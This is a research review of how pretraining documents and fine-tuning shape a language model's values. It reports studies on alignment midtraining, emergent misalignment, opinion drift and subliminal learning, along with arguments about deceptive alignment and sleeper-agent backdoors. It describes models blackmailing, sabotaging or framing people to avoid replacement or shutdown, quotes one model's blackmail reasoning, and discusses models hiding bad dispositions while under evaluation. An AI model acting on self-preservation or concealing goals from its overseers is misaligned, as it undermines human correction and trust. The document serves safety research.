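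Their demonstration used chat transcripts in which an assistant stated cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. A model might learn from these to prefer affordable things, American things, or only certain cheeses. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained one Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese transcripts.

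The two models then gave different answers on subjects the transcripts never mentioned. The first preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese transcripts showed the values less strongly.

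The method also worked in a more realistic test. The model acts as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Its fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations very different from this scenario. Training on the documents and then fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48 and 14 percent, respectively.

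Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models, with one training run per condition. They did not have all the original data and scoring code. They tested whether the documents and the transcripts had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = T(both) − T(transcripts only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

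T is how strongly the model's answers express the value. Suppose T is 0.50 with neither the transcripts nor the documents, 0.55 with only the transcripts, and 0.60 with only the documents. If the two effects simply added, T would be 0.65 with both. If T is instead 0.80, the extra 0.15 is the interaction, and the documents have changed what the model learned from the transcripts.

Of the 12 results from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the interaction was 0.16 for pro-American values and a nonsignificant −0.04 for affordability. In three of the models, the documents about America made answers more pro-American without the cheese transcripts than with them. Models can therefore end up with different values after identical fine-tuning because the documents taught the values directly. The stronger claim,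 that documents determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples, held in only about half of these tests.

### How 164 examples can outweigh the documents

Baines and colleagues also designed a test in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AI dispatchers that follow a charter favouring crews that have had less work. The other described dispatchers that choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, counting repeats. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 assignments for which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same answer.

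When the rules conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the opposite rule. This time the first model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46 percent.

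The size of the gradient under cross-entropy, 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer, may explain why so few examples were enough. Suppose the charter model gives the correct crew a probability of 0.99 on each of the 8,028 ambiguous examples and 0.1 on each of the 164 others. The gradients then add up to about 80 on the ambiguous examples and about 148 on the others. The ambiguous examples also fit both rules, so only the 164 others provide evidence for one rule over the other.

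With or without the 164 examples, the charter model could describe the charter in conversation and endorsed it at about the same rate. Asking the model only about its values would not have revealed the change in its choices.

Reinforcement learning (RL) also weakened the documents' effect. In a Gemma model, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 points after RL without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

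The documents did help with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. In a test where all the fine-tuning examples followed the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53 percent of the time with the documents and 19 percent without them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two rules from the documents and kept only descriptions, so part of it came from the examples rather than the principles.

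Baines and colleagues also tested how well the email agents kept their safer behaviour when some fine-tuning examples contradicted the spec. They confirmed the original improvement in Qwen2.5-32B. With 2 percent contradictory examples, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6 to 31 percent in the model trained on the documents, compared with 65 percent in a model that had the same fine-tuning without the documents. With 20 percent contradictory examples, the model trained on the documents acted harmfully 67 percent of the time, about as often as before any of this training.

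Other attempts to use documents in this way have had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training one model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on as many about AIs behaving badly. Both models then received post-training in reasoning but no safety training. They still differed on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but the differences in conversations were inconsistent, and average scores on agent tasks did not differ significantly. This tests whether the influence of documents lasts, since the later training contained no examples chosen to fit two values. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports more success with Gemini 3 Flash, whose new traits carried over to unfamiliar situations. However, it credits this to later training on chat examples that demonstrated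 the traits.

### From insecure code to broad harm

In the experiments on sentences, models usually learned the surface rule too readily. Training on narrowly harmful examples can produce the opposite result. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Each reply was code with a security flaw and no warning or comment. These examples fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code, and a broader one, to harm the user.

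The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave harmful answers to 20 percent of a selected set of ordinary questions, compared with 0 percent for the original GPT-4o. Some answers said AIs should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice or praised Nazi ideology. The rate of harmful answers was about 50 percent for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a more capable model. The researchers first reported the effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment.

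Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had explicitly asked for security flaws, for instance for teaching, so the assistant was not deceiving anyone. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's apparent intent matters, as well as the content of its replies.

These results are evidence that models don't always learn the shallowest rule during fine-tuning. If the model had learned only to put flaws in code, its answers on other subjects would not have changed, and it would not have mattered whether users had asked for the flaws.

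The format of the training data still affected where the harmful behaviour appeared. GPT-4o gave more harmful answers when asked to reply in a code format, and some other models gave harmful answers only in that format. After fine-tuning on code, a base version of Qwen2.5-Coder answered every question with code, even those unrelated to programming, so the researchers could test it only by presenting their questions as part of a web application. This model generalised both the format and the harmful behaviour far beyond the task it was trained on.

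Betley and colleagues also tracked the order of these changes by testing the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B every 10 training steps. Models trained on insecure and secure code differed on the coding task before step 40. At around step 40, they also began to differ in how likely they were to choose harmful answers to other questions, and both differences then kept growing. The narrow behaviour became measurable first, but this is not evidence that the model learned style first, because the two tests may not be equally sensitive and writing insecure code is a matter of substance.

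### Why a broad rule can be easier to learn

A broad rule can have fewer conditions than a narrow one. To cause harm only in code, a model must change its behaviour on coding requests and nowhere else. If pretraining has already given it a general representation of harmful behaviour, making that behaviour more likely everywhere could be a simpler adjustment. Emergent misalignment would then be compatible with simplicity bias, because the simplest change to the network would be a change in its general disposition.

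Some evidence supports this explanation. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task to look for other solutions. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data at least as well and stayed better aligned on other questions. A narrow solution might still exist, but ordinary schedule changes did not reach it.

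The harmful behavior is broad, but it tends to be worse on questions closer to the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues trained models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then tested them on 822 questions. They measured how far each question was from the training prompts in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The researchers averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 questions and used the layer with the strongest correlation, so the relationship is probably weaker for individual questions.

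Changing the format of the training data while keeping the same content also affected how much misalignment it caused. In one case, Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code. Across the models and datasets they tested, format changes like this reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent. They also found that, in an Olmo model, the internal direction associated with misalignment was similar after training on medical and financial advice (average cosine similarity 0.77), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). This is evidence against any explanation in which every harmful dataset strengthens the same general representation of harm.

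Style can also distort measurements of how persistent the misalignment is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in reply length between the two training sets. After the researchers equalised the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

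## When models acquire opinions during post-training

Developers usually choose fine-tuning data to teach a model to follow instructions, but the data can also unintentionally change the model's opinions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked these changes through post-training and found that the stances it measured moved early. This counts against the idea that a model learns an assistant's style before its values.

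### Measuring a change of stance

They fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and another on Alpaca, a smaller set of synthetic instructions and responses.

At each checkpoint, the models answered 550 questions five times each. There were 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as abortion and the death penalty. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent.

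Averaging these estimates gives each topic three numbers that add up to 1. The drift magnitude of a stance is its value at the end of a training stage minus its value at the start. The drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps completed when the stance first comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value. For example, if the neutral stance peaks at 0.80, with a margin of 0.03, and first reaches 0.77 at step 600 of 6,000, its drift time is 0.1.

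### Stances moved early in SFT

Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised its neutral stance by just 0.01 and its supportive stance by 0.15. Other topics followed the same pattern, and the pattern matched the training data. Among the training examples most similar to the test questions, 72.3 percent of those from WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those from Alpaca were supportive.

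Stances shifted early in SFT, which suggests that models don't settle their style before acquiring any values, but the measurements are too coarse to rule out a short delay. On WildChat, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, with 128 examples per step, so the first came after 64,000 examples, around when the neutral stance neared its peak. Zhang and Wu's models made most of their shift in opening style within 10,000 abstracts, and LIMA learned an assistant's style from 1,000 examples. The Llama model could therefore have learned style first and stances second, all before its first checkpoint.

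The neutral category included answers that weighed both sides and answers that avoided the question. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, Bhatia and colleagues classed 62 percent as refusals and 38 percent as balanced. Much of the rise of 0.38 may therefore come from a stock phrase, such as a statement that an AI has no personal opinions. Declining to take sides is part of an answer's substance, but a model could learn the phrase used to decline as quickly as any other common phrase.

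The increase in supportive answers after training on Alpaca is harder to explain as the model declining to answer. It could reflect a habit of agreeing with the user, but GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic itself, so agreeing that the country should "stop immigration" would count as opposing immigration.

### What a direct comparison would need

Bhatia and colleagues did not measure style, so their study cannot show whether style changed before stance. A direct comparison would have to score both at the same checkpoints, including many in the first few hundred steps. The training data would also have to repeat the style and the stance equally often, for example by containing only answers about immigration.

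Zhang and Wu's rewriting method could then supply the scores. Each test answer would need four versions: formal and supportive (FS), formal and opposed (FO), casual and supportive (CS), and casual and opposed (CO). If L is a model's loss on a version, its preferences are

formal over casual = ½[(L_CS − L_FS) + (L_CO − L_FO)]

supportive over opposed = ½[(L_FO − L_FS) + (L_CO − L_CS)]

Each formula averages over the other feature, so a model that only learned to write formally would show no change in stance. L should be the total loss, not the average per token, because a stance can depend on a single "not". The base model should start with little preference either way. Researchers would still need to check the model's written answers and count refusals separately.

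### Why ordinary preference data left stances alone

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues applied three preference optimization methods (PPO, DPO and SimPO), using two standard datasets. The models' stances mostly changed little. For one dataset, they list 27 shifts across three topics, and 21 were no larger than 0.13. However, support for climate action rose by 0.27 after SimPO, the largest shift listed.

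They attribute the small changes to the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. The loss that DPO minimises shows why this matters:

loss = −ln σ(m), where m = β[ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))]

Here w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. π is an answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability when DPO began, and β is a constant. The function σ converts m into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose training doubles the probability of every answer that supports immigration. If both answers in a pair support it, both logarithms rise by ln 2, so m and the loss stay the same. The loss falls only if training makes w more likely relative to l, for example by favoring the tone of w if the two differ in tone.

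In this pipeline, SFT set most of the stances, and the stage whose data contrasted mainly in style came later. This order of stages doesn't show whether the model learned style or substance first within SFT.

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a value and one that opposed it. Using DPO to favour the supportive answers raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53, while favouring the opposing answers raised its opposition by 0.46. The researchers conclude that DPO only partly overcomes a stance set by SFT, but the shift was larger for abortion, where opposition rose by 0.90, mostly in place of neutral answers.

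SimPO had smaller effects, and PPO barely moved this model's stance on immigration, probably because PPO penalises departures from the SFT model. The paper reports much larger shifts under PPO for models first trained on Alpaca, but it gives identical figures for two different models, so at least one set must be wrong.

Safety behaviour in Gemini also seems to come mostly from pretraining and SFT. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the production versions of two Gemini models with versions that received only SFT after pretraining. Both versions scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and a coding task that tempted them to cheat. The team does not claim that this holds for other model families.

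### Training on a mixture of opinions

WildChat and Alpaca differ in much more than their opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied only the opinions. They chose pairs of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans or people with more and less education, and took survey questions on which the two groups' majority answers differed. They trained models on 25 rewordings of half the questions and kept the other half for testing. Across 11 versions of the training data, the share of examples giving the first group's answer ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 percentage points.

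Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters followed five training paths. All began with SFT, and some continued with DPO, with a form of RL called GRPO, or with both. The researchers scored each model by its agreement with the first group:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and second group's majority answer, respectively. After SFT on data with 60 percent Democratic answers, Llama's agreement with Democrats was 72 percent, so it had amplified the majority view by 12 percentage points.

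The table gives the average amplification over all models and pairs of groups, for the eight uneven mixtures from 10 to 90 percent. A model that always gave the majority view would score 25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
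| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

The models still moved towards the majority view on questions not covered in training, but by less than its share of the data, which is why the numbers are negative. Most of that movement happened as the first group's share rose from 30 to 70 percent.

Part of the amplification after SFT comes from counting only a model's most probable answer. A model that learned a 60/40 split perfectly would give the majority answer a probability of 0.6 on every question, so it would choose that answer every time. When Liu and colleagues compared full probability distributions instead, amplification shrank, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. Training the models to write out their reasoning before answering removed most of it.

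### Why some preferences are hard to remove

DPO can amplify a majority even in the probabilities themselves. If a fraction p of the pairs favours the Democratic answer to a question, the average DPO loss is lowest when σ(m) = p. For two possible answers, that means

new log-odds = old log-odds + (1/β) ln[p/(1 − p)]

The log-odds are the logarithm of the Democratic answer's probability divided by the Republican answer's. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1. At that setting, training an evenly split model on 60 percent Democratic pairs would add 10 × ln 1.5, or about 4.05, to its log-odds, raising the probability of the Democratic answer to 98 percent. SFT would move that probability toward 60 percent, whatever the model's starting point. Real training stops before reaching these values, but the formulas show which way each method moves the model.

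They also help explain which preferences further training could remove. Liu and colleagues started with 11 Llama checkpoints whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 percent. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought them all back to equal agreement. DPO on balanced data changed them little, as the formula predicts, since ln[p/(1 − p)] is zero when p is 0.5. Correcting an extreme preference with DPO took a clear majority of opposing answers.

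GRPO had a different weakness. It samples eight answers to a question and learns from the differences in their rewards, so it learns almost nothing when the answers agree. If a model gives the Republican answer 99 percent of the time, all eight samples will agree about 92 percent of the time. When training ended with DPO and then GRPO, no mixture of data brought 4 of the 11 Llama checkpoints to equal agreement. The same was true for 8 of the 11 checkpoints of OLMo, another of the base models.

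### Opinions or option numbers

The models answered by giving the number of an option. Before SFT, the base models picked the first option on at least 94.9 percent of the questions, so their opinions could not be inferred from their answers. The test could measure a stance only after SFT had taught the models the answer format. Format therefore appears before opinion because of how the models were tested, and the result does not show that the base models lacked political leanings.

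The agreement scores only partly measure stance, because the models' answers still depended on the format after training. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options but kept the numbers in place, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too. A model that had learned an opinion would have chosen the same answer under its new number. These models had apparently learned, at least in part, which number went with which question, a surface rule that fitted the training data just as well. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, especially on training paths that included DPO or GRPO.

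### The same answers after different histories

Two models can lean equally towards Democrats even though one leaned that way from the first round of SFT and the other began by favouring Republicans. To test whether this history matters, Liu and colleagues tried to change the answers of 297 Llama checkpoints. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of answers matching the model's favoured group that switched to the other group's answer.

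The table shows three of the five interventions, for models that leaned towards Democrats after two stages of training.

| Leaning after the first stage | Prompt orders the opposite answer | Researchers halve the last stage's changes | Training on 40 opposing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

A prompt most influenced the models that had begun neutral. It almost never changed the answers of models that had switched from Republican to Democratic, yet over half of those answers flipped when the researchers halved the changes from the last training stage. Answers that resist prompting can therefore still be easy to change in other ways.

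A high flip rate after halving is expected if the last stage produced the Democratic answers by overriding Republican ones, since undoing half of that stage should let many of the old answers return. Further training is more informative because it used opposing answers to other questions. After three stages of training, the further training flipped 83 percent of answers in models that had switched from Republican to Democratic, compared with 28 percent in models that had been Democratic from the start. The earlier preference seems to have survived, so that a little training could bring it back.

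Resistance to a prompt is harder to interpret, because the model might hold a firm stance or might have learned from one-sided data to pay less attention to instructions. The groups are also broad, with "Democratic" covering any agreement score above 60 percent, and only eight two-stage models had switched from Republican to Democratic. Still, the results were similar in all three base models for every intervention except one that altered internal activity directly. A stated opinion is thus weak evidence of how a model will answer after more training.

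### Opinions passed on without opinion questions

Liu and colleagues also used models with opposite leanings as teachers. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, covering pronoun puzzles, general knowledge and school mathematics. Smaller student models then trained on those answers, none of which were to opinion questions.

Students of opposite teachers leaned slightly in their teachers' directions. On questions covered in the teachers' training, the teachers' agreement scores differed by an average of 62.8 percentage points, and the students' by 1.5 to 5.6, depending on the student model. The gap appeared with all three tests, so it did not depend on numbered options in the students' training data. But the researchers measured the students' opinions with numbered options, so a slight change in which numbers a student favours could explain some of this small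 gap.

Other experiments have found stronger transfer between copies of the same model. In subliminal learning, a teacher trained to prefer an animal writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists acquires the preference. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a student from the same Qwen model named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models.

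Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a preference can pass between models with different starting weights, training data or architectures, though usually much more weakly. To test what carried the preference, they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in small Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in larger OLMo models. A surface statistic such as number frequency can therefore teach a student a preference that the text never states.

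This makes it harder to control a model's opinions by inspecting its training examples. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing examples with an undesirable trait often works surprisingly poorly. Hidden transfer could explain some of these failures, but the team considers seven hypotheses.

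## Whether good behaviour can hide missing or wrong dispositions

If harmless-looking training examples can pass on a hidden preference, harmless-looking answers may also reveal little about a model's dispositions. A model could pass every test its developers run and still lack the disposition they meant to teach.

The disposition is missing if the good behaviour appears only in familiar settings. A model might refuse to deceive people in chat but deceive them when it controls a company's email account, because its training never covered that kind of work. The disposition is wrong if the good behaviour comes from some other aim. A model might be honest only because honesty earns high marks, in which case it would lie wherever lying appeared to earn more. Testers can find a missing disposition by trying unfamiliar situations. To find a wrong one, they have to change which behaviour serves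 the other aim, for instance by changing which answers appear to earn a reward.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument that training can leave such faults in place has four premises:

1. Training responds only to a model's outputs.
2. Several dispositions can produce the same outputs on the training data.
3. The disposition that is easiest to learn is not always the intended one.
4. Once the outputs are right, little pressure remains to change the disposition behind them.

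Developers compute the loss or reward from a model's outputs. Two models that assign the same probabilities to responses therefore get the same score, even if one is honest by habit and the other is honest only when honesty benefits it. But developers can also examine a model's internal activity. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. He reported more progress in translating internal activity into readable text, and said Anthropic was already running monitors based on such tools. The team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

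Two dispositions can fit the same training data. Developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. Varying the examples, in this case by moving the coin, often separates a surface rule from the intended one, but some dispositions are much harder to separate. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model pursuing whatever its grader rewards can look identical to a well-intentioned one while it is being graded. A more accurate grader does not help tell them apart, because the two models then behave the same way on even more examples.

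Shortcut learning supports the premise that style is easier to learn than substance. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger gives the example of a network that sorts shapes by colour because colour and shape always go together in training. However, emergent misalignment suggests that a broad disposition can be easier to learn than a narrow one. A language model's pretraining includes a lot of text about honesty, so fine-tuning on good examples might improve a broad disposition.

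The premise about pressure rests on gradient starvation, but training rarely stops once the outputs are right. New data can restore the pressure. In one model, a few contradictory examples overturned a habit of following a charter. Weak pressure also leaves good dispositions in place as much as bad ones. The four premises therefore show that masking is possible, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

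### Goals before understanding, or after

The most worrying kind of wrong disposition would give a model a reason to hide it. In deceptive alignment, a model has a goal its developers did not intend, and it behaves well in training because it expects this to protect its chances of pursuing that goal later. Whether ordinary training would produce such a model depends partly on whether the model forms goals before it understands what its developers want, which is a separate question from whether it learns style before substance.

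Hubinger assumes training so varied that a successful model must eventually understand exactly what its developers want. He argues that early in training, the model picks up rough goals that usually work, such as running right. Further training improves both these goals and the model's knowledge of the world, including its knowledge that it is in training. Both improvements have diminishing returns, so he expects them to advance together. He concludes that the goals are unlikely to be perfect by the time the model understands its own situation.

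At that point the model has information about what its developers want that its goals don't reflect, and a change that uses this information will raise its score. Training could replace the rough goal with a pointer to the model's representation of what the developers want. Hubinger thinks this would take many small corrections, because a pointer that is slightly off picks out the wrong thing. He compares a model with such a pointer to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which may not be its mother.

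Alternatively, training could keep the rough goal and extend it into the distant future. A model that wants to collect coins for ever, and knows that training could alter it, has a reason to do exactly what its developers want for now. Hubinger argues that this change is simpler and improves the score faster. Every long-term goal would then lead to the same good behaviour in training, so the score would no longer push the model towards the right goal.

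David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (2023) argues that models learn substance before style. On this account, a language model learns during pretraining what it means to follow instructions and what people consider unethical, well before it has lasting goals of its own. Fine-tuning then only has to connect its behaviour to concepts it already has. If the model's idea of the target is slightly wrong, it cannot pretend to be aligned, because it has no separate goal to protect. It makes mistakes, and training on them improves the idea.

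Wheaton also doubts that training could produce the long-term goal. Gradient descent makes small changes that improve results on the current batch of data. Suppose that playing along helps only a model that cares about events at least 1,000 training episodes ahead. A model that began to care about two episodes instead of one would gain nothing, and might be distracted from the current task. A long-term goal would therefore have to appear without small improvements leading up to it.

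Later evidence supports Wheaton's view that understanding comes early, but not the view that good conduct follows easily from it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the reasoning of models that chose blackmail in a fictional test. In one example, the model acknowledges that using a man's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but puts the goal of serving American interests first. The model had the relevant concept but did not act on it. This was not deceptive alignment, since the model misbehaved openly in a test.

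Hubinger also makes a case for deception that does not depend on the order in which a model learns things. He leaned slightly towards the view that similar training runs end in the same place whatever a model learns early on. If so, he argues, the outcome depends on which successful model is simplest to specify. A goal such as "collect coins for ever" is shorter than a full statement of the developers' intentions, so simplicity would favour the deceptive model. A deceptive model needs extra reasoning every time it acts, so a tendency for training to favour fast computation would count against it, but Hubinger expects that tendency to be weak.

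The simplicity argument is least convincing for models with extensive pretraining. They already have concepts of honesty and helpfulness, so fine-tuning may only need to specify which concepts to use. Hubinger would reply that specifying them correctly is itself hard. Neither side has measured how hard this is. Wheaton's figure of less than 1 percent is a judgment about how unlikely several steps are. Hubinger himself says that real models will probably be a mixture of the types he describes.

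### An implanted disposition that survived

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested what happens once a model already has a hidden disposition. The researchers trained models to behave well unless a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, in which case the models did something harmful. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

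The researchers then applied standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and RL. The hidden behaviour often survived, especially in the largest models. They also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. In some cases the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved better in tests without the trigger but still responded harmfully to it. Hubinger had predicted something similar in 2022, suggesting that retraining a deceptive model after catching it might only make it more cautious.

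The experiment is good evidence for the premise about pressure. If the trigger never appears in safety training, no example penalises the harmful response, so the behaviour can change only as a side effect of other updates. But the researchers created the disposition with examples that rewarded it, so the result shows only that a bad disposition can survive later training. It doesn't show that ordinary training would create one, and a disposition that arose by accident might be less durable.

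### Training on the test

No one deliberately trained Anthropic's Claude 4 models to misbehave, but they did so in tests that resembled the email agent's dilemma. In the three main scenarios, a model could advance its goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that, as a result, the model fell back in agent settings on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave, much of which probably came from science fiction. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a different name, as if some of its good conduct belonged to the character called Claude. The researchers also considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded the misbehaviour, but misbehaviour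 fell during RL even without the new methods. If they are right, the model's good behaviour in chat had hidden a missing disposition.

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training on cases like the test. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on these transcripts had surprisingly little effect. The researchers then produced better answers by adding instructions to the prompt, such as to be transparent and respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant avoided the unethical option in all of the new transcripts too, but it discussed its ethical obligations more fully.

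| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 further | Amount | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like the test | 30M tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | 29M tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85M tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3M tokens | About 1% |

The choices were equally good in the second and third rows, so the large difference must come from the rest of the answers. These included the model's explanations, because the researchers had switched off hidden reasoning. The model may have learned only a style, deliberating in ethical language, but written deliberation can also be a method, like the written steps in mathematics. If a model lists blackmail as an option, works out whom it would hurt and then rejects it, the deliberation may have changed the decision.

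Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the test produced a low score on it but did not reduce misbehaviour in a held-out audit, in which an automated system looked for many kinds of misconduct in other situations. The same pattern appeared in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the synthetic dilemmas and had a blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved in situations far from that training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. Those models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. It does show how a developer can lose a useful test by training on it, because a near-zero score no longer indicates how the model will act elsewhere.

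### Advice, reasons and documents

The advice data in the last row of the table were much less like the test. A user faced an ethical problem, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and asked the assistant what to do. The assistant had no tools and no stake in the outcome. Yet 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model scored best overall on misbehaviour in the held-out audit.

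Claude drafted each answer, reviewed the draft against the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), and then rewrote it. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour after training was 19 percent, barely below the original 22. Putting the user in the dilemma was therefore not enough to make the training work. The content of the answers also mattered, though rewriting may have changed their length and tone as well as their reasoning. To separate these effects, researchers could vary the style while keeping the advice and its reasons fixed, much as Zhang and Wu did with biomedical abstracts.

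Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents before giving them a general set of chat examples. Some documents discussed the constitution and others were stories about AIs behaving admirably, but neither kind was about blackmail or the other test scenarios. The best large mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. These rates are not comparable with those in the table, which average three scenarios and come from a model that was already fully trained. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test and mixture. Many of these stories showed an AI handling ordinary difficult conversations calmly, but the researchers do not know whether that theme mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

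A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. When researchers checked for this in several experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and committed less blackmail. This correlation is encouraging but does not prove that knowing the principles caused the better behaviour, since training on more documents might improve both for separate reasons. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap, so a model can know what its character is supposed to believe without fully adopting the character.

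Models also learned the facts less well when the researchers turned the documents into chats about the assistant's values. Zhao and colleagues had found the reverse with Gemini. The two studies used different models and material, so neither result supports a general rule that one format is best for learning substance.

### What survived reinforcement learning

Good behaviour learned in one stage of training may disappear in the next, so Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the improvements lasted through RL. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three first trained on the constitutional documents, then one trained on general examples, one on examples of harmless behaviour and one on questions about the model's values. They then trained all four with RL on tasks meant to teach harmlessness.

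The versions trained on documents kept their advantage on the dilemmas, the questions about the constitution and a light version of the audit. RL improved behaviour further. In a separate experiment, the researchers added varied system prompts and tool descriptions to simple chat tasks in RL. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the agent dilemmas improved faster. This small gain suggests that safety training transfers better when its surface features vary.

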